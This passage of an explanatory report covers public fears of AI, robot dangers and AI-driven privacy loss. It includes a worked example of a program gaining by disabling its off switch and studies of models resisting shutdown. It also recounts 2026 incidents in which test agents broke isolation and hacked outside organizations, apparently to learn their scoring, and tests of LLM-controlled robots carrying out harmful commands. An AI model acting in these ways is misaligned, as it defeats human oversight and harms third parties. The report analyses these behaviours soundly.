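The same problem affects the newest figures. SSRS surveyed 1,015 adults online for the 2025 wave, with a margin of error of 3.6 points (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025, *Survey of American Fears Methods Report*). In 2026 Chapman switched to NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, which surveyed more than 1,200 people. Fear of government tracking fell from 52.7% to 48.9%.

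That 3.8-point drop may be due to chance, so it doesn't show that Americans became less worried about privacy. With samples of this size, chance is a plausible explanation for a difference of less than about five points between waves. Fears unrelated to technology fell further, with fear of corrupt officials down eight points and fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill down seven. Americans may have become calmer, or NORC may have reached calmer people. The 2015, 2025 and 2026 waves come from three different firms, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

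The 2026 survey made news because two fears about AI entered the top ten. AI harming the political process came third, at 51.9%, and AI hurting the economy frightened 49.7% of respondents. Popular Science (2026) reports that the margin of error leaves the order of the third to tenth fears uncertain, and that this was the first year the researchers asked about AI.

That claim is wrong. The 2015 list has two items that name artificial intelligence and two about robots, and Chapman University (2016) gives AI and robots as examples of that year's technology questions. Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024) and *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (Chapman University, 2025) both include AI replacing people in the workforce. *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (Chapman University, 2025) may have added to the confusion by leaving the 2024 figure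 for that item blank. The top-ten places were new, and Chapman's earlier lists had no items on AI harming politics or the economy.

The 22.2% who feared "artificial intelligence" in 2015 and the 51.9% who feared AI "harming the political process" in 2026 don't show that fear more than doubled, because only the newer question included a harm. In 2015, adding a harm ("replacing workforce") to the word "robots" raised the score by five points among the same respondents on the same day.

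Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that AI harming the environment, jobs and personal relationships also ranked among the top 25 fears. People were more worried than hopeful about companies using technology to monitor their employees. All of these things could happen with today's AI or slightly better AI. Respondents who used AI a lot worried about it less, but the survey can't show whether using AI reduces worry or whether people who worry less are more likely to use it.

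### What Pew found in 2026

The Pew Research Center, a polling organization, uses larger samples and has asked every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the latest results, from 3,488 adults in June. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned.

| Year | All adults | Ages 18 to 29 | Ages 65 and over |
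|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern happened between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became famous. Concern then stayed flat while AI improved. From 2024 to 2026, METR's time horizons grew about 180-fold, and the share of concerned adults rose by one point. Public concern therefore didn't track any increase in danger that came with AI's greater abilities.

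The exception is adults under 30, whose concern has risen by 16 points since 2024. Jobs are probably part of the reason. In the same survey, 73% of this group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% two years earlier. Among all adults, the figure was 71%.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, found that 71% thought more use of AI would make their personal information less secure, while only 3% thought it would make it more secure. General pessimism about AI was much less common, with 40% expecting AI to be bad for society over the next twenty years and 16% expecting it to be good.

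On the question closest to the singularity, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. People can think it is advancing too quickly without having heard of recursive self-improvement, for instance because schools and laws aren't keeping up, but this is a milder form of the complaint that defines a singularity. Two-thirds also had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

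### What fear can't measure

The fears on Chapman's 2015 list do not always match the danger. Reptiles frightened 33% of Americans, drunk drivers 26.5%, and zombies 8.5%. Drunk driving killed more than 10,000 people in the United States that year, while venomous snakes kill about five in a typical year.

Christopher Bader, one of the sociologists who run the survey, told Nextgov that people's answers combine how horrible something would be with how likely they think it is. A score of 50% could mean that half the population expects a mild harm or that half is horrified by an unlikely one. This makes answers about a singularity particularly hard to interpret, because believers and skeptics often agree that a hostile superintelligence would be terrible and disagree only about whether one is coming.

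Answers also follow the news. Bader thought that people worried more about their own data in 2015 because of recent data thefts from Sony and the dating site Ashley Madison. News coverage can alert people to a real danger, but it favors sudden, unusual events. Pew conducted both of its 2026 surveys before the July break-in at Hugging Face, so respondents couldn't take it into account. If people haven't heard about a danger, their low level of fear isn't evidence that they are safe.

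People's actions may also differ from what they say. In the survey where 71% expected AI to make their information less secure, 35% had a smart speaker at home and about half used chatbots. These users may not be very worried, or they may think the convenience is worth the risk. Bader's explanation is that people are most afraid of things they depend on and can't control. Someone whose job requires a chatbot may use it every day and still fear it.

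Surveys of fear can show which restrictions voters might support and whom they would trust to enforce them, but they are much weaker evidence of how dangerous robots are or how much privacy people have lost. To measure those, researchers have to count injuries and examine what companies and governments do with data.

### Does talk of catastrophe hide present harms?

Some critics think warnings about superintelligence do harm by drawing attention away from problems that AI already causes. The argument became prominent in March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without consent and the growing power of a few companies. *Popular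 Science* made a related point about the 2026 Chapman results, contrasting "nebulous doomsday warnings" with the spread of misinformation and the lack of regulation.

This charge contains two claims. One is that frightening predictions make the public care less about present harms. The other is that these predictions use up the limited time and money of journalists, officials and researchers.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts the public from its immediate harms in "Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms" (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose the analysis to suit the results. Participants read news headlines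 that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described harms it was already doing, or praised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they had read, participants were considerably more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the idea that people who worry more about one danger must worry less about others.

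One limit of the experiments is that reading a few headlines once is very different from being exposed to years of news coverage. Another is that participants can tell a researcher that every risk is worrying without having to choose among them. A stricter test would give them a fixed sum of money to divide among the risks. The claim about officials and journalists needs different evidence, because legislatures have limited time for hearings and newspapers have a limited number of reporters. Testing it would require comparing what legislatures and newspapers spent their time on before and after the warnings became prominent.

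## How dangerous are actual robots, and would a singularity need them?

People use the word "robot" for a factory arm that crushes a mechanic, a military drone that finds its own target, and an AI that nobody can switch off. These dangers have different causes, so a remedy for one, such as a fence around the factory arm or a treaty on drones, may be useless against another.

### How robots kill people at work

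*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths involving robots, identified from a federal census of work deaths. That is about 1.6 deaths a year, compared with roughly 5,000 a year from all work injuries in the country.

Few of these machines resembled robots in films. Of the 41 robots, 34 were fixed in place, and in 32 cases the robot hit or crushed someone while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, often while a worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Typically, someone went inside the robot's safety cage without cutting the power, and the arm resumed its program with the person in the way. In the first American case, in 1979, an arm that fetched parts struck a man at a car plant and kept working for half an hour before anyone found him.

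Deaths have not risen in step with the number of robots. Layne counted 19 in the first half of the period and 22 in the second, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. The exact total is uncertain. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, still fewer than three a year, and cites the same federal agency, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The two counts may use different definitions of a robot, since Layne notes that the word has no agreed definition.

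Injuries are much more common, but most are minor. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved only medical care or no more than a week off work, and one was for a death. About a fifth were for strains and similar injuries, for example from lifting parts. Yearly claims fell by half over the period, perhaps because of new safety standards. Large employers in Ohio can insure themselves, so these claims probably miss some serious accidents at the biggest plants. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019.

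Mobile robots tend to cause different injuries from fixed ones. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) analyzes 77 severe accidents in the United States between 2015 and 2022. Fixed robots mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile ones mostly broke legs and feet.

### How many humanoid robots are there?

Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to an estimate by the research firm Omdia reported in Fortune (2026). TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) cites another firm's estimate of about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The Chinese company Agibot shipped about 8,400 of those. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that Agibot expects total shipments of 40,000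 to 50,000 robots for the year, which would require far more shipments in the second half than in the first.

Shipments are a poor measure of useful work. Named factory deployments are still small. Toyota, for example, put seven Digit robots to work in Canada in April 2026, according to IIoT World (2026). UBTech, another Chinese maker, hopes its Walker robots will reach 80% of human productivity by 2027, reports MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Elon Musk predicted that thousands of Tesla's Optimus robots would be working in the company's factories by the end of 2025. By its results call for the second quarter of 2026, Tesla had not publicly disclosed a single verified production robot from its new line, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

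Humanoid robots will need different safeguards than factory arms do. Engineers can fence off an arm and make it safe by cutting its power. But a humanoid is supposed to walk among people, and a walking robot falls over when it loses power. The American injury records end in 2022, before humanoids were common, so they can't show how dangerous humanoids are.

### Weapons that people direct

An autonomous weapon, whatever it looks like, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once someone has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. A drone isn't autonomous if a pilot chooses its targets by remote control. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI. Warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since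 about 1980.

Nobody knows how many people autonomous weapons have killed. Reuters has linked weapons with autonomous functions to the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. But some drones can attack with or without a person choosing the target, and public information often doesn't show which happened. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that drones and autonomous weapons had pursued retreating fighters in 2020. The panel named the Turkish Kargu-2 drone but did not establish that the drone had chosen its own targets or killed anyone.

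These weapons can be dangerous without being intelligent. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. A weapon that matches sensor data to a target profile may do both badly. The UN human rights office also warns that armed groups and criminals could get hold of these weapons. Better AI might make them cheaper or harder to evade, but people can already build and misuse them without a singularity.

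Governments have spent 13 years discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections over procedure also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

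The talks ended after 4 a.m. on November 21 with a compromise. Over the next two years, government experts will draft an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This is less than the finished treaty that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted by the end of 2026, and less than 163 countries had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before.

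Some observers and former military officials think countries should be ready to consider negotiating outside this framework, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Governments negotiated outside it to ban antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined either treaty, so this route would probably produce stronger rules that don't bind the countries whose weapons matter most.

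### Why might a machine resist being switched off?

Singularity writers describe machines that could be dangerous even if nobody meant them to harm people. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that without careful design, even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

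Nick Bostrom later called this idea "instrumental convergence". He argued that machines with very different final goals would share sub-goals that help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. He also argued that a highly intelligent machine can have almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might pursue something as pointless as making paper clips.

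Suppose a program's only goal is to find as many large prime numbers as possible in a year. It finds 100 a day, and there is a 20% chance that its owners will try to switch it off halfway through. It could spend a day disabling the off switch, or 30 days getting a second set of computers that would double its speed. It would find no primes while doing either.

| What the program does | Primes if the owners leave it alone | Primes if they try to switch it off | Expected total |
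|---|---|---|---|
| Only looks for primes | 36,500 | 18,250 | 32,850 |
| Disables the switch | 36,400 | 36,400 | 36,400 |
| Obtains more computers | 67,000 | 30,500 | 59,700 |
| Does both | 66,800 | 66,800 | 66,800 |

Doing both roughly doubles the expected total. The order would be the same if the program were translating pages or designing medicines at 100 a day. The program doesn't need a fear of death, a hatred of people or a body, only a goal that it can't achieve while switched off. Omohundro called his chess player a robot, but his argument doesn't depend on it having a body.

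The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador objected in 2019 that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, and that machines didn't evolve. This is a good objection to the scenario in *The Terminator*, but it doesn't apply to the table, which doesn't include a wish to dominate.

The kind of goal matters more. If the owners ask for only 1,000 primes, the program finishes in ten days, and neither disabling the switch nor spending a month on new computers would help. Bostrom replied that a machine with a limited goal might still gather resources to make more certain that it had succeeded. That is possible, but only if the program's goal gives weight to very small chances that it has failed.

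The table also rests on the assumption that the program never gets caught. If its owners would immediately notice tampering and shut it down before it found any primes, disabling the switch would be the better choice only if the chance of discovery were below about 10%. A weak machine would therefore do better by obeying. A much more capable one might be confident of avoiding discovery, which is why this argument is closely tied to superintelligence. Good behavior by a weak machine is therefore limited evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

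The most serious objection to applying the argument to current AI is that developers don't give it a single goal to maximize. They train it on text, examples and ratings, which can produce a mixture of habits, including obedience. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of simple mathematical environments, the best strategy for most goals tends to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. But training doesn't pick goals at random, and a trained system may not follow the best strategy for any goal.

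Experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown have had mixed results. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in tests, even after an explicit instruction not to. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a similar test and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When researchers told it clearly that allowing shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared.

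The DeepMind result is good evidence against a survival instinct in that model. It is weaker evidence against Omohundro, who expected machines to resist shutdown because they had tasks to finish. Encouragingly, a clear instruction was enough to change the model's priorities, though Schlatter's results suggest this doesn't work for every model.

### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents have already harmed outside organizations without using robots. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

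Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on July 30. Its models had broken into three real organizations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. In these cases, the models caused harm through networks and didn't need robot bodies.

METR's investigators thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. People would expect this from systems trained to get high scores. If a system learns to do whatever raises its score, information about the scoring is useful to it, and a company's security becomes an obstacle. METR's explanation doesn't require the agents to have lasting aims of their own, which would give them reason to seek things that stay useful after the test, such as permanent access or hidden copies of themselves.

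Still, score-seeking is a mild form of what Omohundro described. The agents pursued a dull goal by gaining access that nobody had given them. Whether an intruder wants freedom or a better score makes little difference to the victim, but it matters a great deal for predicting what happens next, because developers can change how they score a test much more easily than they can correct a capable machine that hides its aims.

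These incidents support the claim that an AI can do harm without a body or malice. They are much weaker evidence that one could resist a determined effort to stop it, since OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew what they were doing.

### When would a body matter?

An intelligence explosion limited to software could happen on existing computers, so it would not need robots. But computers depend on people to mine metals, make chips, repair power lines and replace broken parts. A machine that killed or disabled these people without having robots to do their work would soon lose its electricity.

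That gives a machine with long-term goals a reason to keep people alive, but not to obey them. It could also get physical work done by paying, persuading or deceiving people, or by taking over networked equipment. For example, AI systems have begun to operate some laboratory equipment remotely, and an AI that gained control of armed drones would not need to build weapons.

Robots would matter most if they could run mines, chip factories and power stations with very little human help. Machines would then no longer depend on people, and the economy could grow without waiting for more workers. Factories build only a few tens of thousands of humanoids a year, many of them slower than a person, which is nowhere near enough to do this work. Better AI could change this by making robots more useful, which would encourage factories to build more of them.

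This is a reason to watch how well AI controls robots. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tests language models on four simple jobs for robot arms, including stacking bowls and capping a pen. It reports that OpenAI's Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat Opus 5 by 24 points. These are large gains within a few months, but the four tasks are a very small part of what a factory worker does.

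### Would a language model refuse to hurt someone?

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues gave four chatbots from December 2023 a list of 31 harmful tasks for a robot and asked whether each was acceptable and feasible. HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, accepted ten of the tasks, ChatGPT eight, Google's Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. All four accepted moving a disabled person's mobility aid out of reach, although the instructions didn't mention permission.

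Every chatbot rejected "sexual predation" when the list named it, but two accepted a description of taking regular photographs in a shower room. The chatbots seem to have recognized the crime more reliably by name than by description.

The researchers also found discrimination when they used separate prompts about people's identities. GPT-3.5, for instance, rated blind and mute people as less trustworthy partners for a robot.

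Azeem and colleagues compared their standard to aircraft safety, where a single critical failure is enough to ground a plane. That is reasonable for a machine that will work around vulnerable people. However, they counted a chatbot as failing if it called a harmful task feasible, which is too strict, because a chatbot can call a theft feasible without agreeing to carry it out. The team ran each version of the prompt only once per chatbot and did not have a robot physically carry out any of the tasks.

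King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) called such robots "currently unsafe", based on tests done almost two years earlier. The chatbots tested were badly out of date by then, but newer models controlling real robots have not done well either.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested seven frontier models that reliably refuse to explain in text how to cause physical harm. When six of them controlled where a physical robot's hand went, they refused harmful instructions in only 18% of 612 trials. Three models that directly controlled the robot's joints refused in 41% of 252 trials. A robot may be too clumsy to complete a harmful task even when the model doesn't refuse, but clumsiness will protect people less as the models improve.

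Some models missed the hazard, some named it without working out what would happen, and some recognized the danger and acted anyway. When the models refused, it was often because they weren't sure what an object was.

A robot can also cause harm when nobody has asked it to. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) reports that large open-weight models, which anyone can download, were good at identifying household hazards when asked about them but much worse at dealing with them during a task. The largest models are often too big to run on a robot's hardware, and the smaller ones that fit are worse at reasoning about safety. *SayDo* (2026) describes a test of this problem that uses eleven tasks, each with a hidden hazard. Each task has six versions that give the model the same information but change how it controls the robot, so researchers can see whether control itself makes a model less careful.

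Training may reduce the gap. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that models trained on examples of reasoning about a robot's physical limits beat every frontier model tested at understanding safety. The Sun and SafetyALFRED results are a reason to check whether this improvement carries over from answering questions to moving an arm.

Engineers can add protection that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The arms in *Inspect Robots*, for example, had a software guard that kept every command within their operating limits. A guard like this can prevent movements that are too fast or too far, and a fence can keep people away from a factory arm. But the software guard can't detect whether an object the arm gently places on a stove will catch fire.

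## How does more capable AI erode privacy?

An AI can harm people by working out things they wanted to keep private, even if it takes no physical action. In this kind of surveillance, someone collects information, links the records that belong to the same person, interprets them, and acts on the result.

Cameras, phones and websites made it easy to collect data, and databases made it easy to link records that shared a name or an account number. Interpreting the data still took a lot of human labor, because only a person could follow a conversation or tell what someone in a video was doing. East Germany's secret police, for example, employed about 90,000 people full time by 1989, roughly one for every 180 residents, and used even more informers. In most countries nobody ever looked at most recordings, which gave people a kind of privacy that no law guaranteed.

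AI removes much of the protection people have when software can't exploit the data collected about them. Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, in which no software could exploit the huge databases that existed, would have disappointed AI enthusiasts, but it would have been a fairly private world.

### What does it cost to watch a million hours?

About 114 cameras running day and night record a million hours in a year. Suppose the police want to find one kind of event, which appears in 100 of those hours. The figures below are round assumptions, not market prices. A human watcher costs $20 an hour, works 2,000 hours a year and watches at normal speed. Software costs 50 cents per hour of recording. It flags 90% of the hours that contain the event and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A person then spends five minutes checking each flag.

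| | People watch everything | Software watches and people check its flags |
|---|---|---|
| First viewing | $20 million | $500,000 |
| Checking flags | none | about $17,000 |
| Total cost | $20 million | about $517,000 |
| Human work | 500 full-time watchers for a year | about five months for one person |

The software is almost 40 times cheaper. Even if it cost ten times as much, it would still cut the bill by three-quarters.

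About 99% of the system's alarms are false, since only 90 of the roughly 10,090 hours it flags contain what the police wanted. Checking the flagged hours adds only about 3% to the bill, so a police force that skips the check saves little money and puts thousands of innocent people under suspicion. Officers might skip it anyway if they have come to trust the system, which is the danger Dennett warned about.

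Software gives whoever is watching two other advantages that the example leaves out. It can store a searchable description of everything it monitors, so the police can later look up who visited a union office. Human watchers would have to start again unless they had happened to write the visits down. The smaller staff also makes secrecy easier, because far fewer people can refuse the work or tell a journalist about it.

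### What ordinary text gives away

Someone who complains online about marking exams, missing the last ferry and paying for a child's braces has revealed their likely job, their rough age and a short list of cities where they might live. A patient reader could always have worked this out, but language models can do it for every account on a website.

Before 2023, most research on privacy and language models examined whether models would repeat personal details from their training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) instead examined what models could infer about the author of a new text, and found that they could infer personal traits at a scale not possible before. Neither of the usual protections worked well. Software that strips identifying details from text left enough clues behind, and training models to refuse harmful requests didn't stop them from making these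 inferences. The paper also studied chatbots that draw out personal information by asking seemingly harmless questions.

A later system called AutoProfiler used four AI agents to extract sensitive traits from pseudonymous accounts. Its developers reported 85% to 92% accuracy, which means roughly one guess in ten would be wrong. An advertiser would accept that error rate, but it is much too high for an official deciding whom to investigate. Even a correct guess about someone's job and city doesn't identify them, because thousands of other people may fit the same description.

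### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Deanonymization, or working out who is behind data or text that carries no name, is older than language models. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that a zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb. But these methods needed data organized in tables. Finding the author of ordinary comments took hours of skilled work, so investigators saved it for important targets.

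Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI could identify the people behind anonymized online accounts. They started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the right answers were known. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each person and let it search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

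The team also tested the agent on interview transcripts that Anthropic had published after partly redacting them to protect the scientists interviewed. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent apparently identified nine, got two wrong, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. This result is less certain because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand, but these scientists had actually been promised some anonymity.

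In three larger tests, the system had to find the right match among thousands of candidates. The table shows how many people it found when the researchers limited its guesses so that 99% were correct.

| What the system had to match | Candidates | Found by the older method | Found with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A LinkedIn profile with a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
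| One person's comments in different Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| One person's Reddit comments from before and after a gap of a year | 10,000 | close to 0% | about a third |

The figure for film comments is low partly because many of those users revealed little. Nearly half had mentioned only one film in both places. When the researchers accepted 90% precision, the system identified 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

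Better reasoning greatly increased the share of people AI could identify in these tests. In the LinkedIn test, searching for similar profiles found only 4.4% of people at 99% precision. Adding a model that reasoned briefly about the likeliest candidates raised this to 36%, and letting it reason for longer raised it to 45.1%. Longer reasoning also doubled the share found in the film test. A skilled investigator would have noticed the same clues, so the main change is in the cost of identifying people.

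Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests probably overstate how many people an attacker could find. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and two halves of one person's comments resemble each other more than a public account and a secret one would. The models may also have seen some of the Reddit and Hacker News comments in training. The team estimates that the method would still find about 35% of Reddit users among a million candidates, at 90% precision, but this extrapolates well beyond the data.

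The agent's errors matter more when it is run on more accounts. If a government ran it on a million accounts and it performed as it did on Hacker News, it would name about 669,000 people correctly and 74,000 wrongly, at a cost of between $1 million and $4 million. Real anonymous accounts reveal less, so the agent would name fewer people correctly, but the number it names wrongly might not fall, because it can still mistake a person it can't find for somebody else.

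Websites can make such attacks harder by limiting bulk downloads of their users' posts. AI companies can look for customers who misuse their models, but the researchers doubt that this will work, because each step of an attack looks like an innocent request to summarize or compare texts. AI can also help protect privacy by rewriting a post to remove revealing details before its author publishes it, but this doesn't protect old comments that other people have already copied.

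### Robots as sensors

Home robots connect the fear of robots to the fear of lost privacy, because a robot needs sensors to find its way around a house. In the best-known leak, the images came from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner. In 2020, workers in Venezuela who were labeling pictures from inside homes to train the company's object-recognition software shared at least 15 of them in social media groups, including pictures of a child and of a woman on the toilet.

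iRobot replied that the images came from paid testers and employees who had signed consent agreements, and that no customer's data was involved. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) examined the agreements. They said that iRobot could use images for machine learning, but never explicitly said that other people would look at them. One signature also had to cover everyone in the house, including children and visitors. Better AI might reduce this particular risk, since software that needs fewer labeled examples needs fewer strangers to label them.

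In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a worse flaw in the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. Anyone who found a certain web service could, without logging in, see where the dogs were and watch through the cameras of those that were online. Makris told Axios that he couldn't say whether the flaw was deliberate or the result of sloppy programming (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025). Unitree blamed hackers who had illegally obtained a key, shut the service down, and said its newer models were unaffected.

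Later that year the same two researchers helped examine one of those newer models, the G1 humanoid. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, called it a "covert surveillance node", which overstates their evidence. In ten minutes of recorded traffic, the robot sent reports to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. The reports covered its battery, joints and running services. The robot has cameras and microphones, but the researchers could not confirm that it sent any pictures or sound.

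The reports were only about 4.6 kilobytes each, far too small to contain video. However, the paper also gives a data rate of about one megabit per second to one of the servers, thousands of times more than those reports would need. It is unclear what else the robot was sending. Alias Robotics' *Insecure Humanoids* says the reports continued after Unitree updated its software. Alias sells robot security and led the original study, so an independent test would be more convincing.

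In February 2026, engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with the company, and DJI's servers mistakenly treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Lichtenberg (2026). He could have watched live video from inside strangers' homes. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) reports that DJI has since issued a fix.

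People caused these leaks through poor security, vague agreements and careless handling of images. None of the robots was intelligent enough to spy on anybody by itself. In the DJI case, AI helped one curious owner do what might once have taken a specialist. Smarter robots could still make the problem bigger, because more people would want one at home. Someone else controlling a humanoid could also use its hands as well as watch through its cameras.

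### What governments do, and what the law forbids

China's Xinjiang region has the best-documented system that combines all four steps. For its 2019 report "China's Algorithms of Repression", Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in the region. The app fed a central database with details such as people's blood type, electricity use and travel, and showed officers whom to investigate. Reasons for suspicion included using too much electricity and often leaving home by the back door. Much of this needed only simple rules. For example, if a car's driver wasn't its registered owner, the system could send an officer to find out why.

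Less ambitious systems also cause harm when people act on their mistakes. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial-recognition software matched his driver's license photo to a blurry image from a shop camera. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial-recognition match.

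The European Union has the broadest legal limits. Under its AI Act, several practices have been illegal since February 2025:

- building facial-recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- using people's faces or other physical traits to infer their race, politics or religion, with narrow exceptions
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone
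- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- identifying people in public places in real time for policing, except in cases such as a search for a missing person or a terrorist threat

The AI Act doesn't cover systems that governments use only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it leaves out some of the most powerful surveillance. The GDPR, the EU's older data-protection law, requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data and to tell people what it collects. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues therefore argue that the reports the G1 sends without telling people may be illegal in Europe.

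The United States has no comparable national law. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar data from brokers without one. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in 2024, but the Senate never passed it. Some states go further, such as Illinois, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect someone's fingerprint or face scan and lets people sue companies that don't.

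Many American rules control how the government obtains records but place few limits on what it may infer from records it already has. That made sense when inference was the difficult step. Finding the clinic, the church and the lover's apartment in a phone's location history once required a person to read it closely, but software can now do this.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

This gap in the law was central to a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude on classified networks and demanded the right to use it in all legal scenarios. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

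The company's chief executive explained why on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". He argued that where such surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up.

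His objection to autonomous weapons was that today's AI is not reliable enough, though he accepted that they might one day be vital for defense. As AI improves, that objection should weaken, while the objection to surveillance should get stronger because surveillance produces a more complete picture of each person.

The Pentagon answered that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. This is a serious point, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. The Pentagon's demand that every lawful use be allowed doesn't prove that it was planning mass surveillance. But meeting that demand would leave the law as the only protection, and the law permits the purchases that worried Amodei.

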